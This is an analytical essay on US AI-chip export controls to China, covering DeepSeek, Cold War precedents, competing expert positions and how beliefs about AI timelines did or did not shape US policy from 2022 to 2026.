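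Keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA would mean selling them chips good enough that they want to use them. *How Much Progress* compares the performance of the best chips the US controls with the best it doesn't, and finds that the recent relaxation of export controls could shrink the gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If AI transforms the world in 2028, that's a large compute advantage to give up to keep a software market in the 2030s.

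### DeepSeek and the effects of scarcity

Chip scarcity can also encourage better algorithms, because developers who can't improve a model by using more chips have to get more out of the ones they have. Critics of the controls most often cite DeepSeek as an example.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on Nvidia's H800. Allen told Congress in 2025 that the H800 was a degraded H100 that Nvidia developed for China after the October 2022 controls. Its main weakness for training was the slower links between chips, which leave processors waiting for data. According to Stratechery, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. CUDA doesn't allow that, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote instructions in PTX, a lower-level language for Nvidia chips.

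Other efficiency gains came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it contains many specialised sections called experts and activates only a few at a time. DeepSeek also compressed the data the model keeps about earlier text to save memory, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16- or 32-bit ones. Thompson argues that DeepSeek's choices make sense only for a company limited to H800s, and that with H100s it would probably have used a bigger cluster and optimised less. This is better evidence that scarcity caused the improvements than their timing alone.

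The training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made headlines. That figure is plausible. By Thompson's numbers, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips running at maximum speed would need about 14 days to train on 14.8 trillion tokens at 333 billion operations each. The run took the equivalent of about 57 days on those chips, so they only had to average about a quarter of their maximum speed.

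But the figure covers only V3's final training. Allen notes that it leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of running the model for users. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that it leaves out the data centres, chips and staff. The 2,048 chips were only about 4% of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had. Thompson thinks DeepSeek probably trained V3 partly on the outputs of American models, in which case OpenAI or Anthropic had already paid for some of its progress. Carnegie still judged that DeepSeek had trained a highly capable model more efficiently than its American competitors.

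Defenders of the controls reply that efficiency multiplies the value of compute, so a more efficient method is worth more to a developer with more chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. If a company has 11 times as many chips as its rival and both double their efficiency, it still has 11 times as much effective compute. Thompson largely accepts this, and points out that reasoning models like R1 get better results by using more compute. Cheaper AI may also lead people to use much more of it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

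The reply is weaker when American companies can't copy the method. Under the simple model in the previous section, with efficiency growing fourfold a year, a secret Chinese method that doubled efficiency would shorten China's lag by six months. Some of DeepSeek's tricks, such as reserving processors to manage slow links, don't help American companies because they make up for a handicap that the H100 doesn't have. These tricks reduce the damage from the controls, but they can't put China ahead.

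DeepSeek's success also came early. ChinaTalk argued in response to the headlines that hardware controls work with a delay and had not yet had time to take effect. DeepSeek was using chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Chinese developers would show that efficiency can make up for the controls over a decade only if they kept up as their American rivals got better chips.

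Some evidence suggests that scarcity has changed Chinese research more broadly. Jin and colleagues found that after 2022 it shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models and running or adapting them with less compute, but they don't establish that the controls caused this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, arguing that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because AI increasingly improves without more computing power. It also argues that getting AI into wide use matters as much as having the best model. If small, cheap models provide most of the economic benefit, China could do well with far less compute than the US, even if the largest models remain American.

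### What Cold War controls achieved

The closest historical precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the US and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Historians disagree about how well it worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", while *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's effect is hard to separate from the failings of the Soviet economy.

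Estimates from the time differ widely. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But in 1986 the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. According to Merton, the agency thought export controls were only "possibly" a reason and blamed poor production and management more.

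The Soviet Union often failed to use the technology it did get. Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Installing new equipment could make factory managers miss their quotas. Engineers who copied a Western plant tended to finish after the West had moved on to something better.

China is much better than the Soviet Union was at adopting and improving foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, where Chinese firms did both and now supply about 80% of the world market. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* rejects the Cold War comparison partly for this reason, and calls today's controls "at best a short-term palliative". If the Soviet Union lagged mainly because of its economy, the same controls should hold China back less.

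China also trades far more with the countries trying to restrict it than the Soviet Union did. The Warsaw Pact never accounted for more than 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those countries have more to lose from controls, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals. On the other hand, China needs lithography machines that only ASML makes, and the Soviet Union didn't depend on any one company in this way. Lithography machines are also harder to smuggle than chips, which fit in a shoebox, and they need constant servicing.

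Even a delay at the low end of Mountain's range would matter if transformative AI is close. Anthropic hopes to gain at most two years by 2028. Over a decade, the same delay would be less useful, and CoCom's history suggests that it would also be harder to maintain. The committee worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was short and its members mostly agreed on it. By the 1970s, governments were asking for thousands of exceptions a year, and some ignored the rules. The US has already used the current controls in bargaining. By August 2025 it had allowed sales of the H20 and chip-design software again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. To last another ten years, the controls would have to survive three more presidential elections and changes of government in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

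## Positions that do not fit the division into short and long timelines

In the arguments described so far, both for and against controls, the controls hurt China most in their first years and weaken as China builds its own chip industry. Some analysts think this pattern is wrong, or that it leaves out the years that matter most.

### Too late, or beside the point

In 2025 the policy researcher David Manheim argued that policy on chip production matters little on any timeline. If AI starts improving very fast before about 2028, countries will have to rely on factories that already exist or are nearly finished. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took about five years to produce chips there. At that pace, a factory announced today would open at the end of 2031.

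For slower progress, Manheim used forecasts in which AI adds 1 to 5 percentage points to yearly economic growth by 2030. A country that kept an extra 3 points to itself for a decade would end up about a third richer than otherwise. Manheim doubted that any country could keep the gains to itself for that long, because AI would spread abroad much sooner. The countries that used AI most would benefit most. If Chinese companies could automate their factories with AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and regulation stopped American companies from doing so, China would get the growth regardless of who made the chips.

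Manheim also thought a ban on sales would work like a large tax, raising the price of chips without stopping the trade. Cheap electricity could then make up for worse chips, since one that uses four times as much power per task can compete where power costs a quarter as much. But this leaves out the price of the chip, and cheap power saves too little to make up for a shortage of good chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, so running it for a year takes about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $600 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while a $20,000 chip that lasts five years costs $4,000 a year.

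In the comments, the researcher Erich Grunewald persuaded Manheim to change part of his conclusion. Grunewald pointed out that controls on finished chips can affect AI models within a year or two, much sooner than controls on tools. He also explained that renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them because developers want control over how a cluster is set up, Chinese privacy law makes some foreign computing difficult, and the US could cut off large rentals. Manheim added a note to his essay conceding that export controls on chips would probably matter.

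Manheim did not concede that chip production policy would. He still expected Chinese investment to "swamp" Western production if fast AI progress began after 2035. Grunewald doubted this, citing an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Manheim replied that the balance would change over a decade or more, especially under an embargo. He also maintained that on the shortest timelines the priority is for countries to cooperate on keeping AI under control, and that fights over hardware make this harder. After these exchanges, his essay remains a serious argument against relying on new Western factories, but a much weaker one against export controls.

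### The years to 2035

Another reply came from Peter Wildeford, who works on export controls. He is a professional forecaster and works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Wildeford objected to treating timelines as either short or long. He thought China could probably catch up substantially in chipmaking after 2035, but was much less likely to do so before then. Controls would therefore matter a great deal from 2025 to 2035, including the early 2030s, which fall between ICLE's two scenarios.

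His main argument is that compute limits how many AI workers each country could run. If the US has ten times as much compute as China and their models are equally good, the US can run ten times as many agents. China could not close that gap by stealing the best American model. The tenfold ratio was reasonable at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also gives the US a tenfold advantage, measured in total operations per second, and says the advantage is growing.

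With ten times China's compute, the US could run ten times as many agents only if both countries used the same share of their compute to run models. A country that copies another's models can use less of its compute for research. If China used 80% of its compute to run agents and the US used 50%, the American advantage would fall from ten times to about six. China's H20s would reduce it further, since they run models much better than one would expect from their arithmetic speed.

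Wildeford expected some benefits to last beyond 2035. Two or three years with more compute could produce better chip-design software, cooling systems and materials, which would help the US build the next generation of chips. He also argued that controls can leak and still work. Russia kept selling oil under sanctions, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to accept $15–20 a barrel less than the benchmark price.

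The oil comparison is weaker than it looks. Sanctions on Russian oil are meant to cost Russia money, so they work if Russia has to sell its oil at a discount. Chip controls are meant to reduce the number of chips China gets, and higher prices may not do that, because a company that isn't short of money, such as DeepSeek, may pay them.

One of Wildeford's examples is also out of date. He noted that DeepSeek had spent much of 2025 failing to train a model on Huawei chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu had produced GLM-5, a capable coding model, using only Chinese chips. GLM-5 doesn't show whether China can make enough of these chips, which matters more for the number of agents. But the argument depends heavily on the 2035 date, for which Wildeford gave no calculation.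 If China caught up by 2030, his decade would shrink to five years.

### Controls that bite later

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas reverses the usual order, arguing that controls can't stop China from keeping up in the near term. He says China doesn't need as much compute as the US, only enough in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American models. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require equal arsenals.

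When he wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. He projected that by the end of 2025 the US would have 14.3 million AI chips. For China he counted:

- 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold before the 2023 ban
- 1.9 million H20s and B20s, later Nvidia chips for the Chinese market
- 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips

These figures add up to 4.59 million chips. The paper's text puts China's total at 4.6 million, but a heading puts it at 4.8 million. The paper's stated American advantage of 9.5 million chips matches only the higher total, since the advantage would be 9.7 million if China had 4.6 million. The count excludes smuggled chips.

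It also treats all chips as equal. If each A800 or H800 counts as a full H100, each H20 or B20 as 0.15, and each Ascend as 0.77 (the score of the 910C), China's total is about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The real figure would be lower because some of these chips are weaker than assumed here. A run on 100,000 H100s would still need only 4% of the 2.5 million, and one on 500,000 would need 20%.

Harithas expects this approach to fail as models grow. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, while a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Going from 100,000 chips in 2025 to 3 million in 2030 would mean roughly doubling every year. The number of chips available to China's best laboratory would have to grow as fast, or the laboratory would fall behind. The main difference from ICLE's long scenario is that Harithas thinks China's need for chips may keep growing faster than its chip industry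 can, while ICLE assumes that the industry eventually catches up.

His near-term claim depends on China pooling its chips, which is harder than owning them. The paper names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as buyers of the A800s and H800s, and these companies compete with one another. China's government does plan to pool compute through the National Unified Computing Power Network, with a target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) by 2025. At the H100's 8-bit speed, that equals about 150,000 H100s across many sites, so most Chinese chips would remain outside the network.

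A laboratory also needs more than one big cluster. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that compute lets developers run more experiments and deploy stronger systems as well as train larger models. Harithas's own figures support this. He attributes 2.21 million H100s to five American laboratories, an average of about 440,000 each, when the largest training runs used 100,000. To match that average, one Chinese laboratory would need more than a sixth of the country's compute. China could probably arrange this, but every other Chinese developer would have considerably less compute.

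There is little public sign of it so far, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger is far smaller than the largest American one. But Harithas expects China to hide large clusters, perhaps in aluminium smelters, where heavy power use would look normal. He thinks the US might learn of major advances one or two years late, which makes his claim hard to test.

Harithas is also unsure that controls will be effective later, because China might train models across several data centres, find algorithms that need much less compute, or develop a different kind of chip. He points to electric cars, where Chinese companies took the lead without first mastering the combustion engine.

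### Selling chips while withholding tools

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson proposes loosening US controls on finished chips and tightening them on chipmaking tools. He argues that Huawei would rather have its chips made by TSMC than by SMIC, because TSMC's are better. If the US allowed this, SMIC would get fewer orders and China would feel less urgency about replacing foreign suppliers. Selling Nvidia's best chips to Chinese AI companies would keep their programmers using CUDA. Stricter controls on tools would stop SMIC from improving, so foreign chips would stay more attractive.

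Thompson has good reason to focus on tools. He notes that SMIC's 7 nm process depends almost completely on Western equipment. He calls the existing tool controls mostly a failure because of their loopholes, but they still seem to have reduced output. ICLE quotes Gregory Allen's estimate that the controls held SMIC's 7 nm production to the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month, when SMIC had planned for hundreds of thousands.

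Thompson accepts that selling the chips would "unleash China in terms of AI". This harm would come early, which makes the plan a poor one if transformative AI is close. He also accepts that stricter tool controls might lead China to develop its own tools, which is the same objection he makes to the chip ban. His plan works better than a chip ban only if tools are much harder to replace than chips, or if China loses interest in replacing the tools once it can buy the chips.

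Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, doubts that China's interest in having its own chip industry depends on American controls. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, he says Chinese leaders have called for less reliance on the US since at least 2014. Miller was discussing controls in general, but his point also applies to Thompson's plan, because selling chips to China won't persuade Beijing to give up on its own industry if it wants one anyway.

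The H200 has since provided a partial test. After the US relaxed its rules in January 2026, it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

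By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those 600,000 have more than two and a half times the compute of all the H20s China probably bought. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

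This is strong evidence for Miller's view. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing decided how many could enter, and Brookings describes Beijing's conditions as designed to continue the push for self-reliance. If Chinese companies use their remaining H200s abroad, they gain compute while Huawei keeps much of its market at home. For Thompson's purposes, that is worse than a ban, because China gets the chips and still has a reason to replace them.

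But the test doesn't cover his whole plan. The H200 is well behind Nvidia's best chips, and the US has not let Huawei return to TSMC. Beijing also had reason to worry that Washington would change its rules again. A lasting offer of the best chips might have tempted Beijing more, but would also have given China much more compute in the years when Amodei expects transformative AI.

The table compares these positions with the usual claim. Thompson gives no dates, so the entries for his plan are inferred from his argument. The entries for Harithas after 2035 are also inferred.

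| Position | Transformative AI before 2030 | From 2030 to 2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual claim | Controls are worth most | Their value depends on how fast China replaces foreign technology | Controls have little value or have backfired |
| Manheim, after the comments | New factories come too late; chip controls probably matter, but conflict over them may do harm | Tool controls begin to affect supply; adoption matters more as progress slows | Chinese production overtakes the West's; adoption decides who benefits |
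| Wildeford | Controls matter a great deal | Controls still matter a great deal | China has probably caught up substantially, but the earlier lead may still help the US |
| Harithas | China can equip one leading laboratory despite the controls | Controls bite if one model needs millions of chips | Controls keep biting only if those needs outgrow Chinese supply |
| Thompson | Selling chips strengthens Chinese AI at once | China still depends on foreign chips, if Beijing lets companies buy them | The US and its allies keep their lead in chips, unless China has built its own tools |

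## How beliefs about AI timelines shaped US controls, 2022 to 2026

American officials have rarely said in public when they expect transformative AI. The reasons they give for chip controls are mostly military or commercial, so evidence of their views on timelines has to come from speeches, interviews and press reports. A rule's design can also provide weaker evidence of what its drafters expected. The table lists the main decisions and the reasons officials gave for them.

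| Date | Decision | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Chinese weapons, supercomputers and surveillance |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens its chip thresholds, which catches Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Loopholes in the first rule |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Chips for China's military |
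| January 2025 | BIS publishes a worldwide licensing system, the diffusion framework | Keeping advanced AI in trusted hands |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20 | Risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion framework | Burden on companies, damage to relations with other countries |
| July to August 2025 | The government approves H20 sales again | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology, a trade deal |
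| December 2025 | President Trump approves H200 sales | American jobs, manufacturing and revenue |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips abroad | Evasion of existing controls, military and intelligence uses of AI |

### A larger lead, with no date attached

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the controls in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. Earlier governments had followed what he called a sliding scale, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

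Sullivan gave no date for powerful AI, and his reasons did not depend on it arriving soon. He described computing, biotechnology and clean energy as technologies that multiply progress in other fields. He also pointed to the controls on Russia, which he thought could weaken an adversary's forces over time, an argument that fits a long competition at least as well as a short one.

The October 2022 rule had a similar emphasis. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, mentioned China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but this wasn't an American forecast. The rule came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, so it wasn't a response to the excitement ChatGPT caused.

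Some of the officials involved had been thinking about compute for years. Ben Buchanan, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, had argued in a 2020 paper, *The AI Triad*, that computing power, data and algorithms were the three basic inputs to AI, and that export controls were one way to limit computing power. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic, led technology policy at the National Security Council. They probably expected AI to improve a great deal with more compute, but someone can expect that and still think AGI is decades away.

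In October 2023 BIS extended its first rule, which had covered powerful chips only if they also had fast links to other chips, to include chips without them, such as the H800. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, expected to update the rules at least once a year. Two weeks later Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than any model was then known to have used. Officials were now preparing for much larger models, but they still had not said how soon they expected transformative ones.

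In an October 2024 speech at the National Defense University, Sullivan said that experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and that the government had to prepare for the full range of outcomes in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. On this view, the controls are partly insurance. An official who thinks transformative AI before 2030 is unlikely might still want them if being unprepared for it would be very harmful.

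Raimondo, the cabinet member responsible for export controls, was less sure that they could do much. In December 2024, the same month that BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, she told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that American innovation mattered more.

### The diffusion framework

The diffusion framework is the Biden rule easiest to explain by a belief in short timelines. BIS published it in January 2025, during Biden's last week in office. Eighteen close allies could have kept buying chips with few restrictions. Most other countries would have faced a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies. The framework also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most compute-intensive closed models.

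These caps would have angered many friendly governments in order to influence where companies built data centres over the next few years. That is hard to justify if transformative AI is 20 years away, because the chips in those data centres will be obsolete long before then. The caps' end date also suggests that US officials were focused on the years to 2027, though they may have found it hard to set sensible limits further ahead.

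Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI until January 2025, provided more direct evidence that March. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He didn't love the term AGI but thought it would fit. He expected such AI to bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages, and thought it essential for the United States to stay ahead.

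At least one person who helped shape the policy, Buchanan, held a view close to Amodei's. Sullivan told Axios in his last days in office that the next few years would determine whether the United States or China prevailed in AI. But Buchanan gave his forecast after the decisions, and it doesn't show what he expected in 2022 or whether Biden and Raimondo agreed with him.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and American partners and allies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, objected that the framework would have burdened companies and treated dozens of countries as second-tier. He did not dispute Buchanan's forecast or offer one of his own. An official could have agreed with Buchanan about AGI and still opposed the framework, for example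 because it might push those countries towards Huawei.

### The H20 and the American technology stack

The H20 decisions of 2025 had several causes, but there is little sign that a forecast of AI progress was one of them. On 9 April, NPR reported that the White House had put aside a plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need an export licence after all, saying the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

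Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced the government would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. Lutnick also said the sales were part of a trade deal over magnets, which American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. In August, Trump called the chip obsolete and said Nvidia would give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

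Lutnick's argument is the same one critics make about CUDA. It holds only if future market share matters more than what Chinese companies can do with the chips in the meantime. The argument makes most sense if transformative AI is some way off, but Lutnick didn't say it was.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, came closer to saying so. He judged success in the AI race largely by market share, and thought the United States would win if most of the world used American chips and models. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become superintelligent. He argued that the opposite was happening, because the leading models performed similarly.

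Sacks's post is the best public evidence of a Trump official linking AI policy to doubts about imminent AGI. If no company is about to pull far ahead, delaying China by a year is worth less and having a large base of customers is worth more. But Sacks wrote the post almost four weeks after Nvidia announced the reversal, and he had been arguing for wider sales of American chips since at least May. His doubts about a take-off may have led him to favour sales, or they may have given him another argument for a policy he already preferred. He was also disputing a particular kind of take-off, not predicting that AI would take decades to transform the economy.

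### Approving the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, so approving it gave China access to much more compute, and officials could no longer describe the policy as selling China the fourth-best chip.

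According to Bloomberg, officials thought the risk was acceptable because Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. They expected Huawei to be able to make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In June 2025, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If the Bloomberg report is right, the administration had become much less confident that controls were keeping China short of chips.

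The reported reasoning for selling the H200 rests on a belief about how soon China can replace foreign chips, which can matter as much as the date of transformative AI. An official who expects AGI in 2028 but thinks Huawei will have plenty of good chips by 2027 would see the sales as fairly harmless, despite the short timeline. The same official would want to stop the sales if Huawei's production turned out to be much lower. The reasoning therefore doesn't require any doubt about AGI, although such doubts would have made the decision easier.

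Beijing and Washington both ended up limiting the trade. China kept out most of the chips, including 600,000 H200s that had been waiting in Hong Kong. Sacks had said within days of Trump's announcement that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Kok and colleagues reported that Nvidia still held some American licences when it confirmed in November 2026 that it had stopped shipments. By then, the company was in the middle of a scandal about its own ties to China.

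### The affair at Nvidia

On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had developed a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. US intelligence agencies had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*, an Associated Press account (Grantham-Philips, 2026), says that China denies this.

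The allegations mattered for export controls because Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips. In 2025 it was accused of illegally shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China, which it denied. Singaporean authorities investigated the company and questioned Alice Huang. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime, but suspected her of giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning.

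Beliefs about AI timelines featured in arguments both for and against US chip controls, though their influence on policy is hard to separate from military and commercial concerns. In September 2022, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, including advanced chips. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China the next month, citing military uses rather than a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Short timelines were explicit in Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", which predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 and argued that controls could determine whether China matched the US in building it. In August 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that predictions of a rapid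 takeoff to artificial general intelligence had been wrong. He also favored spreading American AI technology abroad to win market share. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.

NVIDIA's board ruled out Jensen Huang's return on 17 November but voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that input from senior US officials left the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. The inquiry continues under a committee of independent directors. Trump called the reinstatement "correct and proper", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

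Trump reportedly knew about the intelligence findings well before newspapers published them. Asked whether he wished he had acted on them sooner, he said "I don't think so". Huang had successfully lobbied the Trump administration for looser limits on chip sales to China, so the scandal cast doubt on one of the main sources of advice behind the policy. It also gave members of Congress from both parties a reason to investigate. The scandal changed the politics of chip exports within about two weeks, although it had nothing to do with how close AGI is.

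### The remote-access rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 15 November and filed it for publication the next day. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's licensing threshold also applies to linked data centres that share resources as one system, so operators can't avoid it by dividing work for Chinese customers between sites. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after receiving its chips.

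The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion, even when nobody mentions a Chinese customer. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing of their own chip purchases.

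Under earlier rules, contract chipmakers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The new rule also leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is from a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to get controlled AI chips made abroad by describing them as something else.

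BIS justifies these measures by what advanced models could do for a foreign military or intelligence service. Its examples include better weapons, cyberattacks, stolen algorithms and disinformation. BIS wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, but does not say when it expects those models to become dangerous. It will consider licence applications case by case, so officials can still approve large rentals.

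The term "super intelligence", which the rule uses throughout for chips and models, is a new name for ordinary AI and implies no view about when superintelligence will arrive. An executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and BIS notes that it was following that order. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. BIS issued the rule before the 60 days were up.

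Judging by the timing, the scandal was probably the immediate reason the rule came out in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. But the idea was older. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said before the release that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Officials wanted such a rule because the use of rented chips was growing.

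The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. In Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The press release does not explain the change, but the White House may have lost confidence in the Commerce Department or wanted the rule to fit its wider dealings with China.

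The same rule formally repealed the diffusion framework, including its category for model weights. A government preparing for transformative AI within two years might have wanted to keep some control over model exports. But the repeal is only weak evidence that the administration expected a longer timeline, since it had promised 18 months earlier to scrap the framework and had never enforced it.

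### The defence bill

Congress may soon take one of these decisions away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would stop American companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

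On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a set of chip bills in the final defence bill. Politico called the endorsement significant (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the three bills needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 5 December, neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it.

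If the bill becomes law around the new year, its 18-month ban will last until at least the middle of 2028. That covers the whole period in which Amodei now expects powerful AI, so someone with his forecast would think the ban well timed. But a temporary ban also appeals to people who measure the American lead in chip generations. By mid-2028 Blackwell will be well behind Nvidia's best products, and Congress could return to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, letting China buy Blackwell while the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead.

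The bill would not stop H200 sales, which the government could still approve case by case. The administration has hinted at further limits. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that he also said sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures. A Bloomberg caption in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) mentions possible new curbs on chipmaking equipment and AI memory. Curbs on equipment would have most of their effect years from now, so they are easier to justify if the contest will be long.

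### Timelines against the other explanations

If beliefs about AGI drove the controls, the controls should have tightened as officials came to expect AGI sooner and loosened as they came to expect it later. The Biden years fit this fairly well. The rules became stricter every year, and by early 2025 Buchanan expected AGI within a few years. But officials also tightened the rules because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits, which they would have had to address whatever they believed about AGI. Belief in short timelines helps most to explain the diffusion framework, which went far beyond closing loopholes and did serious diplomatic damage.

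Beliefs about AI timelines do a poor job of explaining controls under Trump. His administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and approved them in July, and no change in AI forecasts over those three months could explain both decisions. Trade bargaining better explains the approval, since Lutnick openly linked the sales to magnets. It also explains a reversal on the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have closed a large gap, but in November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a truce in which China eased its own controls on rare earths. A government convinced that the AI race would be decided in the next two or three years would have been reluctant to give up a year of enforcement.

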